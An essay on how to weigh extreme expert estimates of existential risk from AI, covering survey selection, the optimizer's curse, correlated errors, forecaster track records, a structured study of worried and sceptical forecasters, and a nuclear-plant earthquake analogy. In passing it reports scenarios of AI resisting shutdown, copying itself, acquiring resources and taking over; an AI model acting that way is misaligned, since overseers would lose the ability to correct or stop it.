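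### Repeating the striking numbers

Publicity changes the mix of estimates again. Suppose one researcher in 20 puts the risk at 90% and the rest put it at 5%. If journalists are ten times as likely to quote a given researcher from the first group as one from the second, about a third of the estimates in the press will be 90%. A single researcher's estimate can also appear in 100 articles, and readers who see it repeatedly may start to think many researchers share it.

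Coverage of the 2023 survey similarly favored some results over others. According to Scientific American, the headlines were all variations on a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity. Grace and colleagues report that the median respondent gave a 10% chance of extremely good outcomes from machines that outperform humans at every task, and that 68% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones.

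O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, argue that a few powerful voices dominate the public debate. In 2024 they asked AI researchers what one thing worried them most, and they analysed 4,260 completed surveys. About 3% named existential risk, while 11% named malicious use and 9% misinformation. This is good evidence that the press gives extinction more prominence than researchers do, but weak evidence of how likely researchers think it is. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% could easily worry more about misinformation, which is already happening. The 3% also leaves out related answers that the team counted separately, such as alignment and control (4%) and human disempowerment (1%).

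Striking statements at the low end, such as LeCun's comparison with asteroids, also get publicity, though those at the high end probably get more because warnings make better headlines than reassurances. A range based on famous people's estimates will therefore usually be wider than one based on a random group of the same size.

### Picking the highest of many guesses

The top estimate in a large collection is likely to be too high even if nobody is biased. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The optimizer's curse*, proved a version of this for decisions. If someone estimates the value of several options, each with some error, and picks the one with the highest estimate, its true value will on average be lower than that estimate. This is because the chosen option tends to be one whose value happened to be overestimated.

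For p(doom), suppose the true risk is 1%, or odds of 1 to 99. Each person's log-odds are right on average, but their errors follow a normal curve with a standard deviation of a factor of ten. With ten people, the highest estimate lies on average 1.54 standard deviations above the truth, and with 1,000 people it lies 3.24 above. The calculation for ten is

odds = (1 ÷ 99) × 10^1.54 = 0.35

which is a probability of 26%. The lowest estimate is just as far below the truth.

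| Number of estimates | Typical lowest | Typical highest |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.03% | 26% |
| 1,000 | 0.0006% | 95% |

A survey of 1,000 equally informed people can thus include an estimate of 95% by chance. The assumed errors aren't especially large. Among the AI experts in the 2022 tournament, the middle half of the answers implies a standard deviation of about a factor of 20, although some of that spread may reflect real differences in knowledge.

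The same problem affects the alarm example, in which each person raised a false alarm 3% of the time. In a group of 1,000, somebody will almost certainly raise one, so we learn almost nothing from hearing only that somebody did. The number of alarms is more informative. In the model above, only about one person in 2,000 would give 95% or more. If 30 people in 1,000 did so, chance errors of the size the model assumes couldn't explain it, and we would have to consider larger errors, a shared argument or real information.

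The curse applies only when someone picks an estimate because it is extreme. An official who searches 1,000 people's estimates for the most alarming one should move it a long way back towards the rest. But if the official chose to consult one of those people before knowing their estimate, and it turned out to be 95%, the official has no reason to correct for the other 999.

Ranking dangers can cause the same exaggeration. In one simulation, an analyst's estimates of 100 threats were typically off by a factor of 100, and the top-ranked threat was overestimated by a median factor of about 60,000. That figure depends on assuming that nearly all threats are tiny, and it falls about a hundredfold if the errors are typically a factor of ten. Independent errors would also lead different analysts to rank different threats first, but in the tournament both superforecasters and experts gave AI the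 largest share of the money. They may share an error, though, which adding more analysts wouldn't remove.

### Whether the worried know more

People who enter the field because they are worried also spend years studying it. Dickens, who puts the risk from AI at 50%, suspects that people with very low estimates don't understand the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims we intend. The forecaster Nuño Sempere replied that such people may understand the problem but disagree with how others frame it.

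*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, a 2025 survey by Severin Field, gives some support to Dickens. Field emailed about 1,090 people, mostly authors of papers at a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 took part. Their opinions formed two clusters. Respondents in one cluster see AI as a controllable tool that will have no goals of its own and that people can turn off if it misbehaves. Those in the other see future AI as an uncontrollable agent that will develop drives for self-preservation and control.

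Members of the "tool" camp tended to know less about safety research, while members of the "agent" camp knew slightly less about practical machine learning. One idea from safety research is instrumental convergence, which holds that AI systems with very different goals would seek some of the same things, such as staying switched on. Among all respondents, 63% had never heard of it or knew little more than the name. People who were less familiar with it tended to agree more that catastrophic risks are overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in their answers.

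Much of this link may come from how Field recruited respondents. Safety researchers made up 9% of the sample, and most of them came from a fellowship that also funded the study. On a five-point scale of agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated, safety researchers averaged 1.57 and academics 3.27. If the safety researchers were also 1.5 standard deviations more familiar with instrumental convergence than everyone else, their presence would produce a correlation of about −0.18, even with no relationship between familiarity and concern among the other respondents. Field also lists the low response rate and self-selection as limitations.

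Even a strong correlation wouldn't show that ignorance causes scepticism, because people who find the danger implausible have less reason to read about it. Field had participants read one of four short texts, three of which warned about advanced technology, and found no clear change in their opinions. One short text is a weak test, but the result gives little support to the idea that sceptics would change their minds if they read more.

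Philosophy of religion raises the same difficulty, as a comment on *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk* points out. Most specialists in that subject are theists, but that doesn't mean most philosophers are. The specialists may have found good arguments for God's existence, or believers may be more likely to choose the subject. To tell which, we would need to know what the specialists believed before they started. The same goes for AI safety, where researchers could ask students for estimates before and after a course and keep track of those who drop out. The AI researchers who had thought most about the subject didn't give lower estimates than the rest, so study at least doesn't seem to remove the concern.

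Selection weakens the evidence provided by the mere fact that someone gave an estimate. If worried people would have entered the field whether or not the danger is real, their presence there is little evidence about the danger. Selection doesn't weaken their reasons, because the strength of an argument that AI systems will resist being turned off doesn't depend on how many people support it. The same is true of a sceptic's argument that they won't.

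### Twenty people and one argument

Estimates are also weaker evidence when people get them from the same source. At the Harvard event, 15 of the 89 attendees had known only a little about the subject. After the talk and discussion, nine of those 15 raised their estimates and none lowered them. Because all nine had heard the same talk and discussion, their changes are closer to one piece of evidence than to nine. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them.

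Statisticians measure this dependence with the correlation between people's errors. If any two of n people have errors with correlation r, their average is as informative as that of

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent people.

| Correlation between errors | 20 people are worth | 1,000 people are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 1,000 |
| 0.2 | 4.2 | 5.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

If the errors in people's estimates have a correlation of 0.5, averaging 1,000 estimates is barely more accurate than averaging 20. A poll that weights everyone equally will therefore give too much weight to a large group that shares an argument and too little to a lone dissenter. Suppose 20 people who accept the same argument put the risk at 30%, and one person with a different argument puts it at 0.1%. The mean of the 21 estimates is 28.6%, but counting each argument once gives 15%. If the 20 were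 sceptics at 0.1% and the dissenter said 30%, the mean would be 1.5%, but counting each argument once would still give 15%.

Counting arguments instead of people can go too far, though. Twenty people who have each checked an argument provide better evidence than one person who has. If each had an independent 30% chance of spotting a fatal flaw, all 20 would miss it only about once in 1,250 cases. But people who spot a flaw usually stop supporting the argument, so we also need to know how many examined it and rejected it. Support from 20 people would be impressive if they were the only ones who had checked it, but not if 200 had. A lone dissenter's argument also doesn't automatically deserve equal weight, since cranks often have arguments that nobody else accepts.

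### What an analyst can correct

Random sampling helps make a collection of estimates more representative, but the answers won't be a random sample if few people reply. O'Donovan and colleagues drew 99,516 names at random from 165,226 authors of AI-related papers. The team reports a response rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who started the survey. The final analysis included 4,260 people, or 4.3% of those invited. A survey should report both figures, along with any known differences between those who answered and those who didn't.

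A random sample of all AI researchers will also include few people who have studied existential risk closely, so it could miss informative extreme estimates. Sampling at random within groups, such as safety researchers, other AI researchers and forecasters, avoids this, provided the analyst reports each group's estimates separately. Volunteers are a poor substitute for a random sample. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, warns that people who volunteer for such surveys may be more concerned than experts in general.

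AI Impacts suggests testing for non-response bias by paying some invitees much more than its usual $50 and comparing their answers with everyone else's. If the better-paid group responds more often but gives similar estimates, reluctance to take part probably has little to do with opinions about risk. Sceptics also need a way to answer without accepting a premise they reject. When Müller and Bostrom asked when human-level AI would arrive, they included a "never" box, and 16.5% of respondents ticked it instead of naming a year by which they would be 90% confident of its arrival. A question about p(doom) could offer "too small to estimate" and "the question makes no sense" as answers.

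An analyst using estimates from the press can choose whom to include before looking at the numbers, for example by taking every speaker at a particular conference. Grouping estimates by argument takes more work, because the analyst has to know what persuaded each person. Surveys rarely collect enough detail for this. Scientific American notes that the 2023 survey, the largest source of p(doom) estimates from AI researchers, didn't ask respondents to back up their predictions.

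## Testing whether the dissenter knows something others do not

An extreme estimate that passes the checks for error and selection may come from someone who knows more than the majority or from someone who is sincerely wrong, and nobody can wait until 2100 to find out which. But someone who knows more should usually have a better record on related questions, or be able to give reasons that others haven't already considered and rejected, and researchers have looked for both.

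### Records of people who make extreme forecasts

People with accurate forecasting records tend to stay accurate, according to a growing body of research cited in *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu, 2021). It therefore seems reasonable to trust someone's extreme estimate more if they once made an extreme prediction that came true.

Denrell and Fang (2010), in *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, argue that correctly predicting an extreme outcome can be a sign of poor judgement. They derived this result from a mathematical model of forecasting, then found the same pattern in two laboratory experiments and in professional forecasts from the Wall Street Journal. Warwick Business School's *Those experts heralded for beating the odds were just lucky* says the professional data covered three years of quarterly forecasts of interest rates and inflation. Denrell (2013)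 reports in *“Experts” Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky* that the forecasters closest to conventional wisdom were the most accurate overall. The analyst who did best on extreme outcomes had the worst overall record.

Extreme outcomes are rare, so a forecaster who uses all the available information seldom predicts one. NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball* explains that people who overreact to hints often predict extreme outcomes, and some of those predictions come true. Suppose inflation jumps in five of 100 quarters, and two forecasters try to predict the jumps.

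| | Careful forecaster | Overreacting forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Jumps predicted | 2 | 30 |
| Correct predictions | 1 | 3 |
| False alarms | 1 | 27 |
| Jumps missed | 4 | 2 |
| Total errors | 5 | 29 |

The overreacting forecaster predicted three of the five jumps, and the careful one predicted only one. If the two types are equally common, and all we know about someone is that they predicted a particular jump, there is a 75% chance they are the overreacting type.

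The field data are thin, covering only mid-2002 to mid-2005. A critic on the markets blog Daily Speculations asked why the study hadn't used more years or more recent ones. But the model and the experiments don't depend on that period.

Research on company analysts seems to show the opposite. In *Financial Analyst Characteristics and Herding Behavior in Forecasting*, Clement and Tse (2005) classified a revised earnings forecast as bold if it was above both the analyst's previous forecast and the consensus, or below both, and as herding otherwise. The bold forecasts were more accurate. Analysts were more likely to be bold if they had been accurate before, had more experience or worked for a large brokerage, and less likely if they followed many industries.

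Clement and Tse also found signs that herding analysts hold back some of what they know. Suppose an analyst has forecast earnings of $2.00 a share, the consensus is $2.08, and new information leads the analyst to expect $2.20. If nervous about standing out, the analyst might raise the forecast only to $2.05. That revision is in the right direction but too small, so anyone who sees it can guess that the new forecast is still too low. Revisions predicted the remaining error more strongly for herding forecasts than for bold ones.

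The two studies are compatible because they measured different things. An earnings forecast can be bold while differing from the consensus by a few cents, whereas Denrell and Fang were interested in outcomes far from the usual. Clement and Tse also compared all the bold forecasts, right and wrong, with all the herding ones, rather than singling out analysts who had one spectacular success. Company analysts can also learn things about a firm that others don't know, and they see the result within months. Being boldly wrong may damage their careers, which discourages them from being bold without a reason.

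Estimates of p(doom) have more in common with the extreme economic forecasts. They can be very far from the consensus, a striking one attracts attention, and nobody will lose their job if a forecast for 2100 proves wrong. An analyst impressed by someone who foresaw the recent boom in AI should therefore ask for all of that person's predictions, including the failed ones. But a poor record doesn't make an extreme forecast worthless. In the table, a jump follows 10% of the overreacting forecaster's alarms, twice the usual rate, so an alarm is still evidence, though much weaker than the forecaster believes.

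The same kind of record can make near-zero estimates look better than they are. Someone who predicts "no jump" every quarter also makes five errors in 100, as many as the careful forecaster, without knowing anything about inflation. Someone who gives every catastrophe a tiny probability will have an excellent record until one happens. A good score in ordinary years is weak evidence of whether they would recognise the exception.

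### Accuracy on AI questions that have resolved

The 2022 tournament allows a more direct test, because the same people answered questions about the near future and about 2100. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had known answers. They covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI. The Forecasting Research Institute scored the forecasts and found that superforecasters and experts answering within their own fields were almost equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Educated members of the public did much worse, at 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

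Individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Both rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual.

Accuracy had almost no correlation with people's estimates of long-run risk, for AI or any other danger. This weakens the common arguments that low estimates deserve more trust because superforecasters are better forecasters, and that high estimates deserve more trust because experts know the subject. Neither group's advantage showed up in the scores on these questions.

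The result is weaker evidence about the people at the extremes. A correlation describes a whole group, and it can be near zero even if three or four people at one end know something important. With 169 participants, chance would often produce correlations of up to about 0.15 in either direction, so the data couldn't reveal a weak relationship. Also, only a few of the 38 questions were about AI, and skill at predicting something like the price of hydrogen may not come with any insight into superintelligence.

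The groups did differ on the AI questions. The table shows the probability each group gave to what actually happened. The first three rows refer to tests of AI systems on competition mathematics, multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects, and comprehension of long texts.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
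| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, but the superforecasters did so by more. All four outcomes largely reflect one fact, that language models improved faster than people expected. Counting that fact once, and using each group's average probability for the four outcomes (24.6% for the experts and 9.7% for the superforecasters), makes it 2.5 times as likely on the experts' forecasts as on the superforecasters'. Someone who started with equal trust in the two groups would then give the experts 72% of the weight. If the four outcomes were independent, the ratio would be about 65 and the experts' weight 98%.

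Even that weight applies only to forecasts of AI progress, not to forecasts of existential catastrophe. A near-zero estimate that assumes slow progress should rise after these results, but one based on how hard it would be to kill everyone needn't change much. The results also don't support an estimate of 99% over one of 10%, since people with either estimate could have expected rapid progress.

Specialists may simply expect their own fields to move quickly. The climate experts' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 per kilogram, and the superforecasters' was $4.50. The actual cost was $7.50. The experts' median forecast for the carbon dioxide that machines would remove from the air in 2024 was 0.60 million tonnes, and the superforecasters' was 0.32 million. The actual amount was 0.01 million. AI specialists also expected more change in their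 field than the superforecasters did, but that made their forecasts more accurate.

The next large group of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%, so the outcome will again provide some evidence about which group better understands the pace of AI, but much weaker evidence about whether such a system is likely to kill anyone.

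### Finding an informed minority from the answers alone

*A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposes a way to identify the people who know more without waiting for any question to resolve. In one example, people were asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most said yes, probably because it is a large and famous city. The capital is Harrisburg, and the minority who knew this also knew that most people would get it wrong. The method therefore asks each person for an answer and a prediction of how others will answer, then selects the "surprisingly popular" answer, meaning the one that is more popular than people predicted.

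Suppose, as an idealised case, that 60% of people would say yes if Philadelphia were not the capital, and 90% would say yes if it were. Everyone knows these figures, starts out thinking the two cases equally likely, and treats their own opinion as evidence about which is true.

- Someone who thinks yes sees a 60% chance that Philadelphia is the capital, and so expects 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 60% = 78% of people to say yes.
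- Someone who thinks no sees only a 20% chance, and so expects 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 60% = 66% to say yes.

Since Philadelphia is not the capital, 60% say yes and 40% say no. The average prediction for yes is 0.6 × 78% + 0.4 × 66%, or about 73%. The actual share is lower, at 60%, so "no" is the surprisingly popular answer even though most people say yes. If Philadelphia were the capital, 90% would say yes against an average prediction of about 77%, and the method would select "yes".

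Prelec and colleagues tested the surprisingly popular method on 490 items, including state capitals, general knowledge, artwork prices, and skin lesions that dermatologists judged benign or malignant. It made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. The improvement was 48% on state capitals but only 14% on general knowledge, where people mostly predicted that opinion would be about evenly split. On the 290 items where the researchers measured confidence, the method made 24.2% fewer errors than a confidence-weighted vote.

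Judging the price of the artworks resembles judging the risk of a rare catastrophe. A typical art professional had a 30% chance of recognising that a $100,000 work was worth more than $30,000, but a majority of the panel recognised it only 10% of the time. Everyone knew that expensive works are rare, and the vote counted this shared knowledge once for every voter. The surprisingly popular method in effect lowered the share of votes needed for a verdict of "expensive" from 50% to about 25%. People who doubt that AI will cause a catastrophe also share the knowledge that past predictions of the end of the world were wrong, and a vote on p(doom) may count this knowledge many times.

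Suppose researchers ask 100 people whether, given current evidence, the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 is at least 10%. Thirty say yes and 70 say no. The researchers also ask each person to predict how the others answered, and which answer they accept depends on those predictions.

| Share of "yes" that yes-voters predict | Share of "yes" that no-voters predict | Average prediction | Surprisingly popular answer |
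|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 13% | Yes |
| 50% | 30% | 36% | No |

In the second row, people overestimate how many others are worried, perhaps because the worried mix mainly with each other and the press quotes them often. In the tournament, the most worried participants similarly overestimated how worried the others were. The method would then count against the high estimates because of a mistake about other people's opinions rather than about AI.

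How well people predict others' answers is a related clue with the same weakness. In the idealised case, the people with the right answer also make better predictions about the others, since their 66% is closer to the true 60% than 78% is. In the tournament, the superforecasters who best predicted other participants' answers gave a median of 0.088% for extinction by AI by 2100, compared with 0.38% for all superforecasters. This could mean that the lower estimates are better informed, or that people with common opinions find it easier to predict what others will say.

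Prelec and colleagues point out that their method can be used on questions whose answers nobody can verify, such as what would have happened under a different policy. Anyone can therefore apply it to p(doom), but nobody can check whether it worked. It finds only the best answer given the respondents' evidence. Some people had learned the answer to the Philadelphia question, but nobody has learned whether AI will cause a catastrophe, and people's opinions may reflect temperament or social circle more than private evidence. The method also outperforms a majority vote only on average across many questions, and p(doom) is a single question. Even in simulations with 50 questions and 30 respondents, its advantage was statistically significant only 40% of the time.

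Powell, Satopää and colleagues (2024), in *Skew-Adjusted Extremized-Mean*, look for a contrarian minority without asking people about each other. They use skewness, which measures how much further a set of forecasts stretches on one side than on the other. If four people say 2%, 2%, 3% and 3% and a fifth says 40%, the long tail on the high side suggests that the fifth may have information the others lack.

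A simpler formula than theirs, based on the same idea, moves the mean further toward the tail by the difference between the mean and the median. The five forecasts have a mean of 10% and a median of 3%, so the adjusted figure is 17%. "Extremizing" then pushes the result away from 50%, on the grounds that people who each hold part of the evidence would be more confident if they pooled it. For example, raising the odds to the power 1.5 turns 17% into 8.5%. Without the skewness adjustment, the same step would turn the mean of 10% into 3.6%.

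With estimates of p(doom), even the direction of the adjustment depends on the scale. The invented panel of ten gave answers from 0.0001% to 95%, with an arithmetic mean of 14% and a median of 4%. In percentages, the long tail is on the high side, so the simplified adjustment treats the pessimist as the possible expert and raises the mean to 24%. In log-odds, the long tail is on the low side, because 0.0001% is further from the rest than 95% is, so the same adjustment treats the sceptic as the possible expert and lowers the result from 1.7% to 0.7%.

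On questions whose outcomes become known, an analyst could try both scales and several strengths of adjustment, and keep the combination that did best. The analyst could also learn how often a lone forecaster with an extreme estimate turns out to be informed rather than careless. But settings that work for elections and wars may not suit extinction, and there is no set of past AI catastrophes to tune them on. Both methods can show that a minority is worth questioning, but on this subject they can't show that it is right.

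### Worried and sceptical forecasters compare reasons

The remaining approach is to ask the two sides why they disagree. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports a study in which the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics in April and May 2023. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were experts, and all 11 had put the probability of extinction by AI below 1% in the tournament. The worried group were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the field. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study, had recommended many of them.

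For eight weeks, the participants read background material, argued on a private forum, and met members of the other group in one-to-one video calls. Most sceptics also attended question-and-answer sessions with specialists on AI risk. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31. They all estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, which the study defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

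| Group | Median before | Median after | Range before | Range after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0000001% to 3% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Worried | 25% | 20% | 4% to 65% | 2.4% to 55% |

The medians changed little, but the participants with the most extreme estimates made larger changes. The lowest estimate, one in a billion, was a typing error, which the participant corrected to one in a million. The participant with the next lowest, one in 100 million, noticed that it was inconsistent with their own expectations. They saw about a 50% chance that events in the next seven years would change their forecast, almost certainly upwards. Someone who sees a 50% chance of soon raising an estimate tenfold, and otherwise expects to keep it, should already give about 5.5 times the current number. This participant multiplied the estimate by ten, and later by ten again, admitting that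 there was little logic behind the second change.

At the other end, the participant at 60% halved the estimate to 30%, partly because the public and leading figures in AI had started taking the danger seriously. The participant at 65% went down to 55% after giving more weight to scenarios in which AI takes over but doesn't immediately kill everyone. Many people would still call a permanent takeover an existential catastrophe, so some of that drop may come from the study's narrow definition. In all, six of the worried participants lowered their estimates, reacting more to news than to the sceptics' arguments, and three of them cited new policy responses.

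The two groups also searched for cruxes, meaning events that would change their minds. They and the organisers came up with about 250 ideas and made forecasts on the most promising. The table gives four of these, with each group's median for the risk of existential catastrophe if the event happens by 2030 and if it doesn't. The researchers calculated the "if not" figures from participants' other answers. Each figure is a separate median, so the figures in a row may not be exactly consistent with each other.

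| Event by 2030 | Chance of the event: worried, sceptics | Worried: risk if it happens, if not | Sceptics: risk if it happens, if not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 25%, 1% | 25%, 22.8% | 1%, 0.10% |
| At least three of five named AI safety researchers halve their own estimates | 20%, 3% | 6%, 32.4% | 0.10%, 0.10% |
| The tournament's median superforecaster puts the risk at 5% or more | 30%, 5% | 28%, 16.7% | 1%, 0.02% |
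| AI solves one of a set of famous open problems in mathematics | 10%, 20% | 20%, 23.8% | 0.12%, 0.10% |

The first event was one of the best cruxes for bringing the groups together, yet the researchers expected its outcome to narrow the gap between a typical pair only from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. This is partly because someone whose estimate is 0.1% can't consistently see more than a 10% chance of later raising it to 1%, since a 10% chance of holding a 1% estimate already accounts for the whole 0.1%. People with very low estimates must therefore expect most evidence to leave their estimates roughly unchanged.

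The problems in the last row included those then unsolved on David Hilbert's list of 1900 and on the Millennium Prize list. The sceptics thought such a result twice as likely as the worried group did, but neither group expected the result to change its own estimate much. These were ten-minute forecasts from 2023, and people may react differently when it happens. Still, neither side's position seems to depend on whether AI can solve mathematical problems this hard.

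Each group would also learn a lot from seeing its own peers change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is probably because people assume trusted colleagues would do so only in response to surprising new information. That is sensible, but it means the 11 sceptics provide fewer than 11 independent judgements.

The groups disagreed more about when AI would become dangerous than about whether it would. One sceptic wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk." Both groups expected powerful AI by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the worried group. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried group 40%, that AI would cause extinction, a halving of the population or very low human well-being. But the worried group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics'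 was 2450. A near-zero estimate for 2100 may therefore come from someone who is quite worried about 2300.

The disagreement about dates reflected broader differences. The sceptics began by assuming that the world usually changes slowly, and distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The worried group started from what happened to other species after more intelligent ones arrived, such as the large mammals that died out when humans reached new continents. If either side has special knowledge, it is mostly in judgements like these, which are hard to convey in a video call.

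The study was small, and its participants were chosen because they argued well and worked well with others. No participant's initial estimate was above 65%, so the study didn't examine the reasons behind near-certain estimates such as Yampolskiy's.

### Rejected or never considered

The 11 sceptics in the follow-up had heard the arguments for AI risk and rejected them. Unfamiliarity with those arguments therefore doesn't seem to explain their low estimates, as some readers had suspected of the superforecasters after the tournament. When the organisers asked each side for the other's best arguments, the two lists largely matched. The worried participants correctly reported that sceptics think killing everyone is very hard and that extinction needs many things to go wrong. The sceptics correctly reported that safety is a difficult technical problem and that competition makes developers careless.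 Some participants still complained that the other side misunderstood them, and people can summarise an argument without fully understanding it.

Other people with low estimates have not read much of the debate. The mathematician Timothy Gowers says this was true of him in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), which divides the debate into layers. The first contains the objections that occur to anyone who starts thinking about the subject, the second contains the standard replies, the third contains the replies to those, and so on. In January 2025, Gowers spent three hours discussing the risk with Yudkowsky. His main objection was that an AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill us. He says that until recently nearly all his objections belonged to the first layer. He had avoided reading more, partly because he feared that it would leave him with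 moral responsibilities he didn't want.

Gowers doesn't conclude that the pessimists are right, and he remains very unsure how worried to be. But his earlier lack of concern was little evidence against their argument, despite his ability, because he hadn't yet encountered its stronger versions. Dissenters can also be unfamiliar with the best arguments against their own view. Rosenberg and colleagues quote a worried participant in the 2022 tournament who had spent so long on a forum about AI risk that he had mostly forgotten that smart people thought recent progress was hype. He was unprepared to explain why he disagreed.

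The Harvard event shows roughly how people respond when they first hear an argument. Most of the newcomers raised their estimates, compared with 39% of attendees with moderate knowledge, 22% of those who knew a great deal and none of the self-described experts. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports a correlation of −0.38 between prior knowledge and the change in estimates. The better-informed attendees had probably already taken the argument into account. The newcomers' new estimates aren't necessarily more accurate, since a persuasive speaker can also move people with a bad argument, and the newcomers knew fewer of the counterarguments.

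An analyst can find out which situation applies by asking members of the majority to state the dissenter's argument and say where it fails. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper on AI debates on a popular podcast, divides the premises behind people's views into definitional, factual, causal and moral ones, and the analyst can sort the answers the same way. If the two sides differ over a definition, such as whether a takeover without deaths counts as doom, they can disagree even if both know the same things. If they differ over a fact, someone may be able to look it up. A causal disagreement, such as whether an AI trained on human writing would pick up human aims, may be testable by experiment. A moral disagreement shouldn't affect the probability.

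The answers can change how much the majority's view counts. In the earlier example of one alarm and nine silences, the probability of the hazard was 51% if the other nine couldn't have seen it and 0.04% if all nine had looked for it separately. If three had looked and the other six had never considered the question, it would be about 7%. If those three had all dismissed the alarm for the same reason, such as a general distrust of long theoretical arguments, their silence would count as little more than one person's, and the probability would be close to 30%.

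## Choosing between dropping, capping, down-weighting and keeping

An analyst who has heard both sides' reasons may still be unable to tell whether an extreme estimate is noise or a tail signal, but has to decide whether to drop it, cap it, down-weight it or keep it. The table applies each treatment to the invented panel of ten, whose estimates run from 0.0001% to 95%.

| Treatment | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds | Range |
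|---|---|---|---|
| Leave all ten as they are | 14.0% | 1.7% | 0.0001–95% |
| Drop the highest and lowest | 5.6% | 2.4% | 0.1–20% |
| Cap the highest at 20% and the lowest at 0.1% | 6.5% | 2.2% | 0.1–20% |
| Give the highest a weight of 1/100 | 5.9% | 0.85% | 0.0001–95% |
| Give the highest and the lowest a weight of 1/100 each | 6.4% | 2.3% | 0.0001–95% |

In the last two rows, the other estimates share the remaining weight equally. For example, the nine lower estimates have a mean of 4.96%, so giving the highest a weight of 1/100 produces

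(1/100 × 95%) + (99/100 × 4.96%) = 5.9%

Dropping an estimate treats the person who gave it as if they had never answered. Capping assumes they may be right that the risk is higher or lower than others estimate, but wrong about how much, so a pessimist's answer still counts as a high estimate. Down-weighting allows that they may be entirely right but gives them less influence than the others.

Capping works badly when two extreme estimates lie on the same side. If the panel's 20% estimate were 90% instead, capping both ends would lower the arithmetic mean only from 21.0% to 20.5%, because the 95% estimate would fall only to 90%.

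A down-weighted estimate still counts toward the range, even if its weight is only 1/100. An analyst who wants a narrower range has to set a minimum weight for inclusion, such as 5%. This removes estimates below the minimum from the range, so the analyst needs as good a reason to set the minimum as to drop them.

### Expert 5 and the earthquake studies

Engineers faced the same choice when they assessed earthquake risk at American nuclear plants, though they had far more data than exists on existential catastrophe. In the late 1980s, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the electricity industry's research body, ran rival studies of how often strong shaking would hit plants east of the Rocky Mountains. Livermore did its study for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the plants. Large earthquakes are rare in that region,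 so both groups relied heavily on expert judgement.

Livermore consulted five ground-motion specialists, who chose models of how shaking weakens with distance from an earthquake. The model chosen by one of them, known in the records as Expert 5, greatly raised the laboratory's estimates of hazard, the yearly chance that shaking exceeds a given strength.

*Guidelines for Use of Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Curves* (US Department of Energy, 1992) set out how the department's nuclear sites should use the two studies. To see how much depended on Expert 5, the department divided Livermore's median hazard at each site by EPRI's, for shaking of 0.20 g (a fifth of the acceleration due to gravity). The table gives the median of those ratios.

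| Sites | Livermore ÷ EPRI with Expert 5 | Without Expert 5 |
|---|---|---|
| All nuclear sites | 1.67 | 1.06 |
| Rock sites | 1.75 | 1.02 |
| Soil sites | 1.68 | 1.24 |

At a typical site, then, Livermore's hazard was 67% higher than EPRI's with Expert 5 and only 6% higher without.

Including Expert 5 also widened the range. According to the Department of Energy, the 85th percentile of Livermore's hazard values was typically about 11.2 times the median with Expert 5 and 7.2 times without, compared with 3.5 times in the EPRI study. Livermore's values roughly followed a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, where a wider spread raises the mean even if the median doesn't change. On such a curve, these ratios would put the mean at about 15 times the median with Expert 5 and six times without.

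The technical objections to Expert 5's model didn't depend on how far it was from the others. Recordings of the 1988 Saguenay earthquake in Quebec generally contradicted it, although no single model fitted them at every distance from 40 to 200 kilometres. The consulting firm Risk Engineering also criticised how the model was derived. Expert 5 had combined eastern data on how the felt intensity of an earthquake fades with distance and a Californian relationship between felt intensity and measured ground motion, which may not hold in the East. The Department of Energy reports that the firm advised deleting the model.

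Livermore's high results had causes besides Expert 5. The firm Jack Benjamin and Associates studied the Savannah River nuclear site in South Carolina, for which Livermore had produced 2,750 possible hazard curves. The highest 21 curves supplied about half of the mean hazard. The highest alone supplied 13% and implied a one-in-7.6 chance each year of shaking stronger than 0.25 g. At that rate, the chance of a century without such shaking would be less than one in a million. The firm traced the gap between the two studies mainly to assumptions about how often earthquakes occur and how large they can get, which were not Expert 5's subject.

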